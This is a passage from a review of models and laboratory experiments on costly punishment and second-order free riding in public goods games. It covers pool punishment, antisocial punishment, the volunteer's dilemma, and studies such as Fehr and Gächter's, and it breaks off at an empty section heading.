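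Panchanathan and Boyd raise a worse difficulty with their model. Mutual aid probably came first, among people who judged each other only by whether they helped and ignored contributions to a project. Suppose a few shunners appear among them and refuse to help neighbours who did not contribute. The neighbours see nothing wrong with not contributing, so they think the shunners are refusing help to people who deserve it, and stop helping them. The longer mutual aid lasts, the more help the shunners lose. A long period of mutual aid therefore makes shunning safer against defectors once it is established, but harder to establish among people who already help each other. Shunners can overcome this only if they mostly meet other shunners, or if groups that shun free riders prosper and others copy them.

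Like Boyd and Richerson's moralists, shunners could also enforce a useless rule.

### Freedom to stay out

*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* describes optional participation as a route to costly punishment distinct from competition between groups. Christoph Hauert and colleagues took this route in a 2007 model in which people can leave the joint project for a small but certain income.

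The option to leave lets the population escape universal free riding. When nobody contributes, the project produces nothing, and people who leave it do better than those who stay. As they leave, the remaining groups get smaller, and contributing becomes more attractive. If the project triples all contributions and divides the total equally, each token returns 0.6 tokens to its contributor in a group of five, but 1.5 tokens in a group of two. Contributors can therefore do well in small groups. Their success attracts more participants, and the larger groups make free riding profitable again. The population cycles from cooperation to free riding to leaving and back to cooperation.

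Punishers can start to spread in the part of the cycle where free riders are scarce, because they have few people to punish and earn almost as much as other contributors. Once common, they make it harder for free riders to return. Punishers may still dwindle by chance while nobody breaks the rule, but if free riding then spreads, people leave and the cycle gives punishers another chance to spread.

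Antisocial punishment can interrupt this cycle. The cycle relies on a few contributors gaining a foothold while they are outnumbered, which is when fines from everyone else would hurt them most. David Rand and Martin Nowak allowed antisocial punishment in a game with optional participation in 2011. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, summarise the result: punishment may then no longer increase cooperation, and becomes a way for players to protect themselves against competitors. Salahshour (2020), in *The evolution of punishing institutions*, notes that antisocial punishers undermine many other models in which cooperation and punishment evolve together. He sees no good reason to leave them out, since experiments have found such punishment in many societies. He also cites earlier work that solved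 the problem for voluntary participation by letting players observe what kind of punishing institution a group has.

A more basic limit is that Hauert's model requires people who leave to give up their share of what the project produces. A fisherman who leaves a crew to fish alone gives up his share of the catch, but a villager who refuses to help build a flood wall still stays dry, so he is free riding. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, accept that Hauert's model fits some forms of cooperation but consider their own more realistic.

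### Waiting for enough punishers

Dienekes illustrates that model with a sheriff and his posse. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles object that earlier theorists assumed each punisher acts alone and automatically. They cite evidence from small societies that people gossip before they punish, and don't punish unless most of the group considers it legitimate.

In the main calculations, groups of 18 people form at random and stay together for 25 periods on average. In the first period, each member can give up some payoff to signal that he is willing to punish. If at least τ other members signal, a punisher contributes and helps punish everyone who doesn't. If fewer do, he neither contributes nor punishes, and loses only the payoff he gave up to signal. Non-punishers free ride until someone punishes them, then contribute as long as the threat remains.

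Punishing also gets cheaper as more people join in, since a target who is badly outnumbered is unlikely to hurt anyone. If m members punish together, each of them pays

k/mᵃ

for each target, with a set to 2 in the main calculations. Doubling the number of punishers therefore cuts the cost to each of them to a quarter, and the total cost to half.

Each punisher spends much less when several members punish together. Suppose contributing costs 1 token and produces 4 tokens for the group to share, a lone punisher pays 1.5 tokens per target, and members who mean to contribute fail one time in ten. A lone punisher would spend 25.5 tokens in the first period to punish the other 17 members. After that, he would spend about 2.6 tokens a period punishing mistakes, while general cooperation would be worth only about 2.7 tokens a period to him, so he would not recover his losses within 25 periods. With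 four punishers, each would spend about 1.3 tokens punishing the other 14 members in the first period and less than 0.2 tokens a period after that.

A punisher does better than a non-punisher only in groups with exactly τ + 1 punishers, where the threat of punishment would disappear without him. In groups with fewer punishers he wastes his signal, and in groups with more he could stop punishing and still benefit from the same cooperation. Punishers therefore never take over the whole population. It settles at a mixture of punishers and non-punishers in which the punishers' gain in groups that need every one of them balances their loss in all the others.

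Second-order free riders can enter this mixture without destroying it. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles added players who contribute when they see enough signals but never punish. These players displaced the original non-punishers, but the share of punishers stayed about the same. If punishers become rarer, a larger share of those left are in groups that need every punisher they have, which stops the decline.

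Whether punishers can spread from very small numbers depends on who meets whom. In groups that form purely at random, a rare punisher seldom meets another and signals at a loss each time. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles also considered groups whose members are slightly related (0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging bands). In these groups, punishers who wait for up to three others before punishing can spread when rare if a contribution produces four times what the contributor gives up, but not if it produces only twice as much. Four punishers in a group of 18 are enough to achieve about two thirds of the largest possible gain from cooperation. In Powers and colleagues' simpler model, by contrast, rare punishers always lost ground.

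The model depends on punishers losing less in total as more of them take part. If their total loss stays the same however many join, punishers have to be far more common to persist. A mob can easily restrain one thief, but people have much less reason to join in punishing someone who can harm all his punishers at once.

The model also requires honest signals. A bluffer could signal that he will punish, contribute in the first period so that nobody punishes him, and leave the punishing to others. To prevent this, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles set the cost of signaling at one and a half times the cost of contributing. Ordinary promises have a much lower cost, so a real group could count enough volunteers and then find that too few of them take part.

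### Sharing the duty by lot

In *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) model groups in which a randomly chosen fraction of the contributors act as punishers. These punishers share the cost of fining every defector. They pay one token for each token of fines, a much worse rate than one token for every three.

When people from the whole population meet at random, sharing the duty to punish produces two stable outcomes, in which either everybody contributes or nobody does. Contributors win only if they start as more than half of the population and the fine and the chance of selection are high enough. In one comparison, players instead sat on a square grid, interacted only with their neighbours and copied neighbours who did well. Defectors prevailed if either none or all of the contributors punished, but contributors won if chance selected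 half of them to punish each time. Contributors who were not selected kept their earnings, while the fines still held defectors back.

Nobody in this model can refuse a turn at punishing, so its second-order free riders are only contributors between turns. Chen and colleagues also ran a version with fixed roles, in which some contributors always punished and others never did. The two groups drifted into separate areas, and the defectors beat both. A rota can therefore make the burden of punishing manageable for people who are willing to do their share, but a group still needs some way to ensure they take their turns.

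### Paying into a pool

Pool punishment only partly fits in this section. Members don't have to punish anyone themselves, but in the models where a pool lasts, it also penalises second-order free riders for missing a payment.

Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared pool and peer punishment in a 2010 model. They found that pool punishment can prevail over peer punishment if it also penalises people who don't pay into the pool, according to *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012). A pool that fines non-payers even when everybody contributes to the project avoids the slow drift that weakens peer punishment.

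Pool punishment can be stable, but the group has to fund it even in rounds when nobody free rides. If someone free rides in one round out of ten, keeping 5 tokens in the pool every round costs the group ten times as much as having a peer punisher spend 5 tokens on each offence. The difference shrinks if the group can put unspent money to other uses, and Salahshour found that allowing this made it easier for punishment and cooperation to evolve.

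Perc's own model puts three types of player on a square grid. Punishers contribute to the project and to the pool, cooperators contribute only to the project, and defectors contribute to neither. Defectors pay a fine γ, and cooperators pay a fraction δ of that fine because their offence is smaller. If each punisher pays β into the pool, he does better than a cooperator when

δγ > β,

which means that the fine for not paying must be larger than the payment.

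The switch between the two outcomes was sharp. Perc ran a case in which the payment was 1 and cooperators paid half the full fine, so the critical value of γ was 2. Cooperators eliminated the punishers when γ was 1.99, but punishers eliminated the cooperators when it was 2.01.

Perc also compared what punishers contributed to the pool with the amount needed to punish everyone who deserved it. The contributions were enough only after cooperators, who did not help fund punishment, had disappeared. In some cases they were enough even when defectors made up as much as half of the population. Perc concluded that second-order free riders threaten a punishing institution more than defectors do.

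That conclusion is stronger than the model can support. The formula lets either punishers or cooperators survive, but not both, so if cooperators remain, no one is left to fund punishment. Perc acknowledges that this result partly conflicts with real life, where tax evaders and taxpayers live side by side. In his model, fines also continue when the pool can't cover them, and even after the last punisher has gone, whereas a real village would soon lose its watchman if it stopped paying him.

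Salahshour's model supports the central point without placing players on a grid. Players from the whole population form groups of nine at random, and each pool divides its money between fining defectors, who don't contribute to the project, and fining people who don't pay into the pool. Punishment did not evolve if the pool spent too little on non-payers, and it also failed if the pool spent almost everything on them, since defectors then had little to fear. Salahshour also let defectors fund a pool of their own to punish contributors. This antisocial pool took over when the project was not very productive but fines were effective. Over much of the range he studied, several outcomes were stable, so the result also depended on the initial mix of types.

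None of this explains how people first come to regard a missed payment as an offence. Sasaki and colleagues call the reasoning circular, because the rule that everyone must pay binds only those who have already accepted it. They conjecture that the first punishers pick on an outsider who can't hit back, and that onlookers conclude from the punishment that he must have done something wrong. They have no data for this, but a group could acquire a rule this way without agreeing to it.

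### Defectors who leave the punishing to others

Antisocial punishers, defectors who punish contributors, have a second-order free-rider problem too. Their punishment protects other defectors from competition, and those defectors benefit without spending anything on it. Szolnoki and Perc found that this free-riding can allow contributors to survive.

Szolnoki and Perc placed four types of player on a grid: contributors and defectors who punish each other, and contributors and defectors who never punish. When the project was productive enough for contributors to survive by clustering together, the punishing defectors had little effect. When the researchers made the project less productive, the contributors always died out in a contest between the two punishing types alone.

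With all four types present, the contributors could win. Near a cluster of punishing contributors, antisocial punishers lowered their own payoffs by punishing the contributors, so defectors who didn't punish did better. These defectors replaced the antisocial punishers there and formed a thin layer around the cluster, which kept other antisocial punishers away from it. The contributors could beat the defectors in the layer, so the cluster grew outwards behind it until contributors occupied the whole grid.

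Lowering the cost of punishment can hurt contributors in this setting. When punishing cost very little, antisocial punishers lost less to the defectors who relied on them, so these punishers survived or even took over. At a higher cost, they could not compete. But if the cost was too high relative to the fine, contributors could not sustain punishment either, and the defectors won.

These results depend on a large population with fixed neighbours. On a grid of 640,000 players, the punishing contributors almost died out before one small cluster began to grow, and in a smaller population they could easily have vanished by chance. When players meet at random, no protective layer can form, and defectors always win if the project is this unproductive. The model is good evidence that antisocial punishment has a weakness of its own, but a small group would be unwise to rely on that weakness.

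### When one punisher is enough

All the models so far treat punishing as a sacrifice, or rely on other people's behaviour to make it worthwhile. In a lasting group, a single punisher may gain more by punishing than he loses. *When Punishment Pays* argues that this is true across much of the range of settings that experimenters typically use in repeated games, and that punishing then poses no second-order dilemma. But if several people could each gain by punishing, they still face the volunteer's dilemma.

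Suppose n people could punish a free rider, and one punisher is enough. Each gains b if anyone punishes, and whoever punishes loses c, which is less than b. In one solution, a particular member always punishes and the others rely on him. But any of the n members could be the one who punishes, and people who can't communicate have no obvious way to choose him.

If they are all alike and choose independently, each acts with the same probability. Let q be the probability that a given member does nothing. Acting earns him b − c for certain. Waiting earns him b unless the other n − 1 members all wait too, which gives an average of b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). He will leave the choice to chance only if acting and waiting are equally good, which requires qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The probability that nobody acts is qⁿ, or

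(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

In the four-player game, punishing costs 5 tokens and brings each contributor 8 tokens in one further round.

| Potential punishers | Chance that a given member acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.62 |

When there are more potential punishers, each relies more on the others, so it is less likely that anyone punishes. But the chance that nobody punishes never exceeds c/b, which is 0.625 here. The size of the stake matters much more than the number of people. If the free rider's reform would last for ten rounds, each contributor stands to gain 80 tokens instead of 8, and the chance that nobody punishes falls below 2% with three potential punishers and to about 6% with a hundred.

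Differences between members can solve the problem completely. Suppose each of three contributors would gain 8 tokens if the free rider reformed, and punishing him would cost two of them 9 tokens each but the third only 5. The third knows that the other two will never punish, so he punishes every time. A larger stake has the same effect as a lower cost. If punishing costs each of the three 9 tokens, but one of them would gain 16 from the free rider's reform, he is again the only one with a reason to act.

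Smaller differences in cost are less reliable at getting someone to punish. If punishing costs one contributor 4 tokens and the other two 5, there is still an equilibrium in which all three decide by chance whether to punish. The member with the lowest cost then acts only 12% of the time and the others 29%, because he has to be idle often enough to keep the other two unsure whether he will act. The chance that nobody acts is 0.44, only slightly lower than before. This equilibrium disappears once his cost falls below about 3.1 tokens. Others remain, including one in which a member with a higher cost does all the punishing, but the member with the lowest cost is the obvious candidate.

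Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary modelled punishment in public goods games as a volunteer's dilemma in 2011. Wojtek Przepiorka and Andreas Diekmann tested the idea in a 2013 experiment and found that, when punishing cost some members less than others, groups could tacitly leave it to the strongest member. Players could do this without a metanorm, as long as they had a rough idea of who was best placed to act.

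Punishers may also have private reasons that the formula leaves out. *Punishment: one tool, many uses* suggests that witnesses may treat a punisher better afterwards, which would raise his stake above everyone else's. But it also notes that people in laboratories punish even when nobody is watching and they will never meet the target again. It suggests this may be because human psychology did not evolve for truly anonymous encounters.

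If a group relies on the member who loses the least by punishing or has the largest stake, the others go back to waiting for each other when he leaves. If he breaks the rule himself, only members who already found punishing too burdensome are left to punish him, much as nobody could punish the top-ranked player in Thompson and Faith's model.

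## Laboratory experiments on who punishes and what happens to those who do not

In laboratory experiments, many people pay to punish others even without the copying, reputations or competition between groups that many models rely on. They do so among strangers and in the last round, when punishing can no longer improve how others treat them. Those who leave the punishing to others mostly go unpunished. When experimenters let players fine each other for how they had punished, the players who had punished nobody tended to fare best.

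### Punishment with nothing to gain

In early 1996, Fehr and Gächter had 112 students at the University of Zurich play the four-player public goods game. Every student played ten rounds in which players could fine each other and ten in which they could not, and the order varied between sessions. Forty students stayed in the same group throughout, while the computer reshuffled the other 72 after every round. Players never learned who had fined them. The program changed the order in which players appeared on the screen, so nobody could build a reputation or target a known offender in later rounds.

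| Average tokens per player | Fixed groups, no punishment | Fixed groups, punishment | Strangers, no punishment | Strangers, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Contribution, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Earnings per round | 24.5 | 23.7 | 22.2 | 19.0 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced fines, before anyone had imposed one. Many players must therefore have expected others to punish.

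In fixed groups, players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about 68% of their earnings for that round to fines. People who had held back some of their tokens usually responded to a fine by contributing more. They did so in 89% of 125 cases in fixed groups, by an average of 4.6 tokens, and in 78% of 368 cases among strangers, by an average of 3.8 tokens.

Punishment among strangers is harder to explain, because a player had less than one chance in 2,000 of meeting the same three people in the next round. Contributions and punishment did not differ significantly when Fehr and Gächter ran a version in which no two players could ever meet again. In 2002 they called this behaviour altruistic punishment. Elster (2005) gives an example in which A pays to fine B for cheating him, and C benefits because B later treats him better. The punishment is altruistic at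 least in its consequences, whatever A's motive was. C is a second-order free rider, even if he would have been willing to punish B himself.

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman found that players in two similar American experiments punished low contributors as much in the last round as before (*On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*). This suggests that players in fixed groups do not punish mainly in the hope of better treatment later, because if they did, they would stop in the final round.

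Most people punish at some point, but not often. Kamei and Putterman's *In Broad Daylight* studied 324 students at Brown University over 15 rounds. In the main punishment stage, 72% of them punished somebody at least once, but the average player did so in only 7.7% of the rounds. These experiments contradict the prediction that nobody will punish, but they don't show that everybody shares the work of punishing.

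### Higher contributions, lower earnings

Fehr and Gächter reported how earnings changed over time but not the overall average. Cinyabuguma and colleagues calculated it from the original data and found that players had earned less with punishment than without it (see the last row of the table). Given what they contributed, players in fixed groups would have earned about 30.2 tokens a round if nobody had punished. Punishment cut that by about 6.5 tokens, and it cut earnings among strangers by nearly 8.

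Punishment reduced earnings mostly in the early rounds. In fixed groups, earnings were higher with punishment from the fourth round onwards, and by the last round they were about 20% higher, a gain of roughly 4.4 tokens. Over all ten rounds, each player still earned 7.4 tokens less in total than without punishment, but two more rounds like the last would have made up the shortfall. Strangers had fallen behind by about 33 tokens and were gaining only about 2 a round by the end, so they would have needed about 16 more rounds to catch up.

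Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment did benefit groups in the longer games. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) doubt that this carries over to settings where punishment does lasting harm. They give the example of hunters who punish a member of their group. If the punishment reduces the next day's catch, everyone eats less and hunts worse the day after, and these losses may cancel any benefit of a longer period. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, by contrast, players received 20 new tokens every round, however heavily others had fined them in the round before.

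These figures also suggest that the second-order problem is smaller in short games, because the people who refrained from punishing were not necessarily free riding on much. In the actual experiments, players often gained little or nothing overall until the punishing had mostly stopped, whereas a bystander in the four-player example gained 8 tokens from a single reform and paid nothing.

### What players did to non-punishers

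Fehr and Gächter's players could not have enforced a metanorm because they never found out who had punished. Cinyabuguma and colleagues removed this obstacle in an experiment with 128 Brown undergraduates, who played 18 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 10 experimental dollars a round and could pay 25 cents to take a dollar from another player.

An extra stage followed every third round. Players saw a list of how much each person had fined low, average and high contributors, and could fine one another again in response. In one version the list covered their own group, and in the other it covered all 16 people in the session without showing who belonged to which group.

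Players who had punished others tended to be fined more than those who had punished nobody, the opposite of what would have happened if the players had held a metanorm. Each dollar that a player had taken from low contributors was associated with another 29 cents of fines against him in the own-group version and 38 cents in the session-wide version. He had already paid 25 cents to impose that dollar, so on average the extra stage more than doubled his cost. Taking a dollar from high contributors was associated with larger fines, 86 cents in the own-group version and 49 cents in the session-wide version. The players evidently objected to antisocial punishment, but they also made punishing low contributors more expensive.

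Low contributors used the extra stage to retaliate against players who had fined low contributors, while high contributors used it to fine players who had fined high contributors. Players who were fined for punishing free riders did less of it afterwards, and so did players who were fined for punishing contributors.

Contributions averaged 8.0 and 7.4 dollars in the two versions, compared with 6.9 and 7.1 in the two earlier American experiments, which had no extra stage. Average earnings rose from 12.5 and 12.9 dollars to 13.3 and 13.4. These gains were not statistically significant in the final analysis, published in 2006. Much of any improvement came from restraint in punishing, as players lost 44% less to ordinary punishment than in the earlier experiments. By the last round, nobody in any of the eight sessions was punishing a group's top contributor.

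Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair found some support for a metanorm in *Punishment, Counter-Punishment and Sanction Enforcement in a Social Dilemma Experiment* (2007). They varied whether players could avenge fines against themselves and whether they could respond to how others had treated third parties. Players punished people who had let somebody else off, which raised contributions, but revenge lowered contributions by more. With five rounds of unrestricted punishment, groups contributed and earned less than with one round.

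### Omission and wrongful punishment

A player can misuse the power to punish by letting a free rider off or by fining someone who contributed. Kamei and Putterman studied how bystanders respond to each kind of misuse. They put 324 students into 81 groups of four, which stayed together for 15 rounds. Each unit a player spent on punishing took three from the target. The experiment had eight versions, which differed in what players learned about each other and when they could respond.

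| What players could see and do | Average contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed identities** | | |
| Could not see who punished | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Saw all punishment, responded in the next round | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| Saw all punishment, responded in an extra stage | 14.9 | 26.4 |
| The same, with a record of past conduct | 18.3 | 29.5 |
| **Identities changed every round** | | |
| Could not see who punished | 14.5 | 26.6 |
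| Saw only their own punishers, responded in the next round | 16.5 | 28.0 |
| Saw only their own punishers, responded in an extra stage | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| The same, with a record of past conduct | 13.7 | 26.6 |

Players hardly ever punished others for failing to punish. Some people who had punished nobody were fined in the extra stage, but in the large majority of these cases the fine was late punishment for free riding. Statistical tests showed no clear sign that players fined bystanders for doing nothing or fined people for wrongly punishing somebody else. Kamei and Putterman say that fines for wrongful punishment were also rare in Denant-Boemont and colleagues' experiment.

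Contributions were highest in the version in which everyone saw all punishment and a record of past conduct, and significantly higher than in the comparison game with fixed identities. Kamei and Putterman attribute the difference to the people who were fined, since bystanders were not enforcing anything. In this version, players retaliated after only 5.6% of fines from someone who had contributed more than they had. They were 7.6 times as likely to retaliate against someone who had contributed no more than they had. Revenge therefore fell mostly on antisocial punishers, and people who punished free riders were fairly safe from it.

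Kamei and Putterman suggest that full information showed players whom the group considered legitimate targets for punishment, so free riders were more inclined to accept a fine. They have no direct evidence of what the players thought. They also point out that a threat can work without being carried out, so players may have feared punishment by bystanders even though it was rare. That fear might explain some of the antisocial punishers' restraint. The argument is a less convincing defence of the metanorm, since so many players across the eight versions never punished in the main stage and nothing happened to them for it.

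Boyd and Richerson's moralists would have fined the people who did not punish. This strategy may still be stable in theory, but few of the students at Brown followed it.

### Whether others reward punishers

Second-order free riding would be less tempting if people rewarded punishers. Kiyonari and Barclay tested whether they do in three experiments, reported in *Cooperation in social dilemmas* (2008). Players could reward cooperators and punish free riders, then respond to how others had used those powers. They did not reward those who had punished free riders or punish those who had not, and they did not approve of punishers more than non-punishers.

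Players supported people who had rewarded cooperators, either by rewarding them in turn or by punishing those who had given no rewards, but they left punishers to bear their own costs. This is awkward for groups that need nearly everyone's cooperation, which Oliver expected to rely on punishment.

Jordan and colleagues found a more indirect benefit of punishing in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016). In their games, an outsider could pay to punish someone for being selfish, and another player then decided how much money to entrust to the outsider. People trusted outsiders who had punished more than those who had not, and the punishers returned more money. The effect weakened when outsiders could also show their character by helping someone directly.

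These findings are compatible. Rewarding a punisher is another contribution to a public good, whereas a player who trusts a punisher expects to get more back and so serves his own interest, as Panchanathan and Boyd's shunners do. A good reputation helps only punishers whom others can recognise later, so it could not have helped the students in Zurich. It also helps less where people have better ways to judge character.

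### Revenge

John Locke warned in the seventeenth century that people who resist punishment endanger those who try to impose it. Fehr and Gächter's design protected punishers from retaliation by hiding who they were. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis removed this protection by telling players after each punishment stage who had fined them and letting them fine those people back. Cooperators then became less willing to punish, and cooperation broke down.

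Kamei and Putterman's version with changing identities and an extra stage for retaliation closely resembles his. Players in it contributed an average of 10.3 tokens, compared with 14.5 when they couldn't see who had punished them. The statistical evidence for this drop is fairly weak (p ≈ 0.08), but the drop is consistent with the earlier results.

The harm depended on when players could take revenge. When they had to wait until after the next round's contributions, they contributed an average of 16.5 tokens. Waiting may let players calm down and give the free rider time to show that he has changed. A stage that exists only for revenge may also encourage players to use it, because they came to the laboratory to make decisions. Counter-punishment is therefore a threat to peer punishment, but experiments that allow immediate revenge may exaggerate it.

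Players also changed their own behaviour to avoid retaliation. In one of the versions with full information, everybody saw who had punished in the first stage, but nobody learned who had punished in the second. First-stage punishment cost only 0.7 tokens per player per round, counting the losses of both sides, compared with 2.9 in the game without a second stage. Second-stage punishment cost another 1.9 tokens, so the total hardly changed. These players were still willing to pay to punish, but many waited until they could do it anonymously.

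Once revenge has started, it can stop depending on the original offence. *I Dare You to Punish Me* studied several rounds of punishment after each contribution decision. In the first punishment round, contributors who punished defectors spent the most. In later rounds, the amount people spent no longer depended on what they and their targets had contributed, and provocation became more important.

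### Fines for contributors

Revenge also explains much of the antisocial punishment in games where players can't identify their punishers. Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that punishment of a group's highest contributor made up 32% of all punishment points in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, but only 8.5% among strangers. A free rider in a fixed group can guess that a high contributor fined him and strike back in the next round, whereas among strangers the punisher is probably in a different group by then.

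In the two American experiments, which also used fixed groups, people who had been fined in the previous round imposed at least 70% of the fines on top contributors, by value. Many of them fined low contributors at the same time, so some may have wanted to improve their relative position. One participant said afterwards that he disliked "goody goody" behaviour.

Fines on top contributors counteract the effect of punishing low contributors. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, each punishment point against the top contributor was associated with a fall of about 1.2 tokens in that player's next contribution, while a point against the lowest contributor was associated with a rise of about 1.0. In the ten-round American experiment, players earned 2.6% less with punishment than without it. Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimate that they would have earned 0.3% more if nobody had punished top contributors,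 although neither difference is statistically significant.

Students in Zurich and at Brown are not typical of people everywhere. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, describes the same ten-round game played by 16 groups of participants around the world. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that players in many places rarely punished generous people, but those in Saudi Arabia, Greece and Oman were as likely to punish them as free riders. By the tenth round, players in Athens and Riyadh were contributing about a third of what they could. Participants in Boston, the most generous, earned more than two and a half times as much as those in Muscat, the least generous.

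Even where antisocial punishment was common, cooperation did not decline during the game, but it never reached the level seen in other groups. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. This is a correlation across a small number of places, so it can't establish which causes which. The finding does show that people who are willing to pay to punish others will not necessarily punish free riders.

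Punishers can also agree on a harmful norm and enforce it. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tested Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can stabilise any behaviour. The experiment changed the public goods game so that contributions lost money for the group as well as for the contributor. Players contributed more when they could punish each other, and earned less as a result.

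### The price of a fine

At a fine-to-fee ratio of 3, a player can pay 4 tokens to cancel a free rider's gain of 12. If the free rider then cooperates, the punisher gains 8 tokens per round, so one round more than repays the fee. At a ratio of 1, the fee rises to 12 tokens, and one round of cooperation no longer covers it.

In 2008, Nikiforakis and Normann varied the ratio of the punished player's loss to the punisher's cost while keeping the rest of the game the same. Kamei and Putterman note that contributions were more likely to rise over time when the ratio was higher. Below a certain ratio, punishment didn't stop contributions from declining, and it left groups worse off than if they had been unable to punish. The usual ratio of 3 therefore favours peer punishment. Experiments that use it show what people can achieve when punishment is cheap, but provide little evidence about settings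 where punishing an offender costs as much as the offender loses.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee cooperation either. At a ratio of 3, students in Kamei and Putterman's experiment contributed about 14 tokens even when they could not see who had punished. Graduate students in Shenzhen, China, who played with the same ratio and endowment but met new partners each round, contributed an average of 6.4. A high ratio also makes it cheaper for antisocial punishers and people seeking revenge to fine others.

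### Outsiders and victims

*Second-Party and Third-Party Punishment in a Public Goods Experiment* (Zhou, Jiao and Zhang, 2016) compared victims and outsiders as punishers. In the experiment, 36 Shenzhen students played a game in which they could fine members of their own group. Another 24 first played in their own groups and then judged members of a different group, whose contributions had not affected them.

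The outsiders used 26% of their opportunities to fine someone, compared with 20% for the victims, and spent an average of 1.6 tokens a round, compared with 0.9. Antisocial punishment made up about 27% of the fines in both versions, but the outsiders' antisocial fines were smaller and their fines on free riders were larger. Contributions averaged 9.8 tokens when outsiders could punish and 6.4 when victims could.

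Zhou and colleagues count this as a net benefit of 2.7 tokens, because contributions rose by 3.4 tokens and the outsiders spent 0.7 more on punishment. But each contributed token adds only 0.6 tokens to the group's total, while each token spent on punishment removes 4, including the target's loss. The average player therefore gained about 2.0 tokens a round from the higher contributions and lost about 2.8 to the additional punishment. The outsiders probably left people slightly poorer, even though they were better at raising contributions.

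In other experiments, third parties were a little less willing than victims to punish. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Fehr and Fischbacher in which 61% of third parties punished people who divided money unfairly, compared with 74% of victims. In a similar game in 2012, Leibbrandt and López-Pérez found that 54% of third parties and 60% of victims punished. In Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma, third parties also punished less often and less severely than victims did.

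Zhou and colleagues suspect that their outsiders were angrier because they had just suffered from free riders in their own groups, whom they could not punish. An outsider who has never been in the victim's place may be less inclined to act. The experiment is too small to settle the matter, as it had only 24 players, who kept meeting each other in new groups. Together, the comparisons suggest that relying on outsiders for enforcement loses some punishers, but far from all of them.

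### Equal players and small stakes

Kamei and Putterman paid players 5 cents per token, so spending 5 tokens on punishment cost a player 25 cents. At that price, anger or a sense of fairness is enough to make many people punish. The experiments are good evidence that such motives exist, because a purely selfish player would not give up even 25 cents. But they can't show how many people would still punish if it cost them a month's income or put them in danger.

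The players also had equal endowments, paid the same price to fine someone and lost the same amount when fined. This equality removes one solution to the second-order problem, since no player stands out as the natural punisher. It also removes a serious obstacle, since no player is too strong to punish. In a group of four, each player could see that at most two others might punish a free rider in his place. The volunteer's dilemma gets worse as that number grows, but we can't tell from groups this small by how much.

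Anonymity protects punishers from revenge outside the laboratory, which probably makes them more willing to punish, but it also keeps them from earning the trust that punishers earned in Jordan and colleagues' study. Kamei and Putterman advise great caution in applying such results to collective problems on a much larger scale.

The experimenters also did much of the enforcement work. They measured every contribution exactly, reported it to everyone and collected the fines. In the version with the highest contributions, they kept a complete and accurate record of who had punished whom. People outside the laboratory would have to gather that information themselves, and each could leave the work to someone else.

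## Experiments in which groups choose and fund a central punisher

People who leave punishment to others may still be willing to pay someone to do it. But each member of the group can leave the paying to others too. Experimenters have tested whether people will pay by giving groups a punishment fund, an authority or a leader and recording who paid for it. With one early exception, players mostly refused to support a fund that fined only free riders. Most paid when the fund also fined people who didn't pay into it.

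### A fund that fined the lowest contributor

The exception is an experiment that Toshio Yamagishi published in 1986, well before Fehr and Gächter ran theirs, in which students fined each other directly. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *State or Nature?*, explain that Yamagishi's players got nothing back from their own contributions to the project, which made free riding especially tempting. Players could also pay into a punishment fund, and each unit in the fund took two units from whoever had contributed least to the project. The fund raised contributions to the project even though paying into it was voluntary.

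One likely reason is that the rule put all the fines on one person. In the four-player game, a free rider gains 12 tokens, so a fund with this ratio would need just over 6 tokens to deter him, or about 2 from each contributor. Players also can't be sure who will come last, so a small fund can worry everybody.

### Moving to a community that punishes

People can also choose enforcement by joining a group that already has it. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players choose every round between a community with sanctions and one without. The experiment tested whether people would submit to enforcement at all, though players punished and rewarded each other directly instead of funding a central punisher. Seven groups of 12 played 30 rounds. In each round, players received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a group project, which returned 1.6 times the total contributed. Everyone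 then received another 20 tokens, which players in the community with sanctions could use to reward or fine others. Each token spent gave the other player one token as a reward or took away three as a fine.

In the first round, 37% of players chose the community with sanctions, and by the last round 93% did. Players there were then contributing 19.3 tokens on average and earning 51.4 out of a possible 52, while those in the community without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. Before the fifth round, however, players with sanctions earned about 6 tokens a round less than those without.

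In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results from five laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, players who chose sanctions did not earn significantly more than the others.

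People who joined the community with sanctions did not have to punish anyone. According to Lo Iacono and colleagues, only about 22% of high contributors punished low contributors in the original experiment, and between 16% and 30% did so in the repeats. Most people who moved were therefore willing to live under sanctions but left the punishing to others.

### Pool punishment against peer punishment

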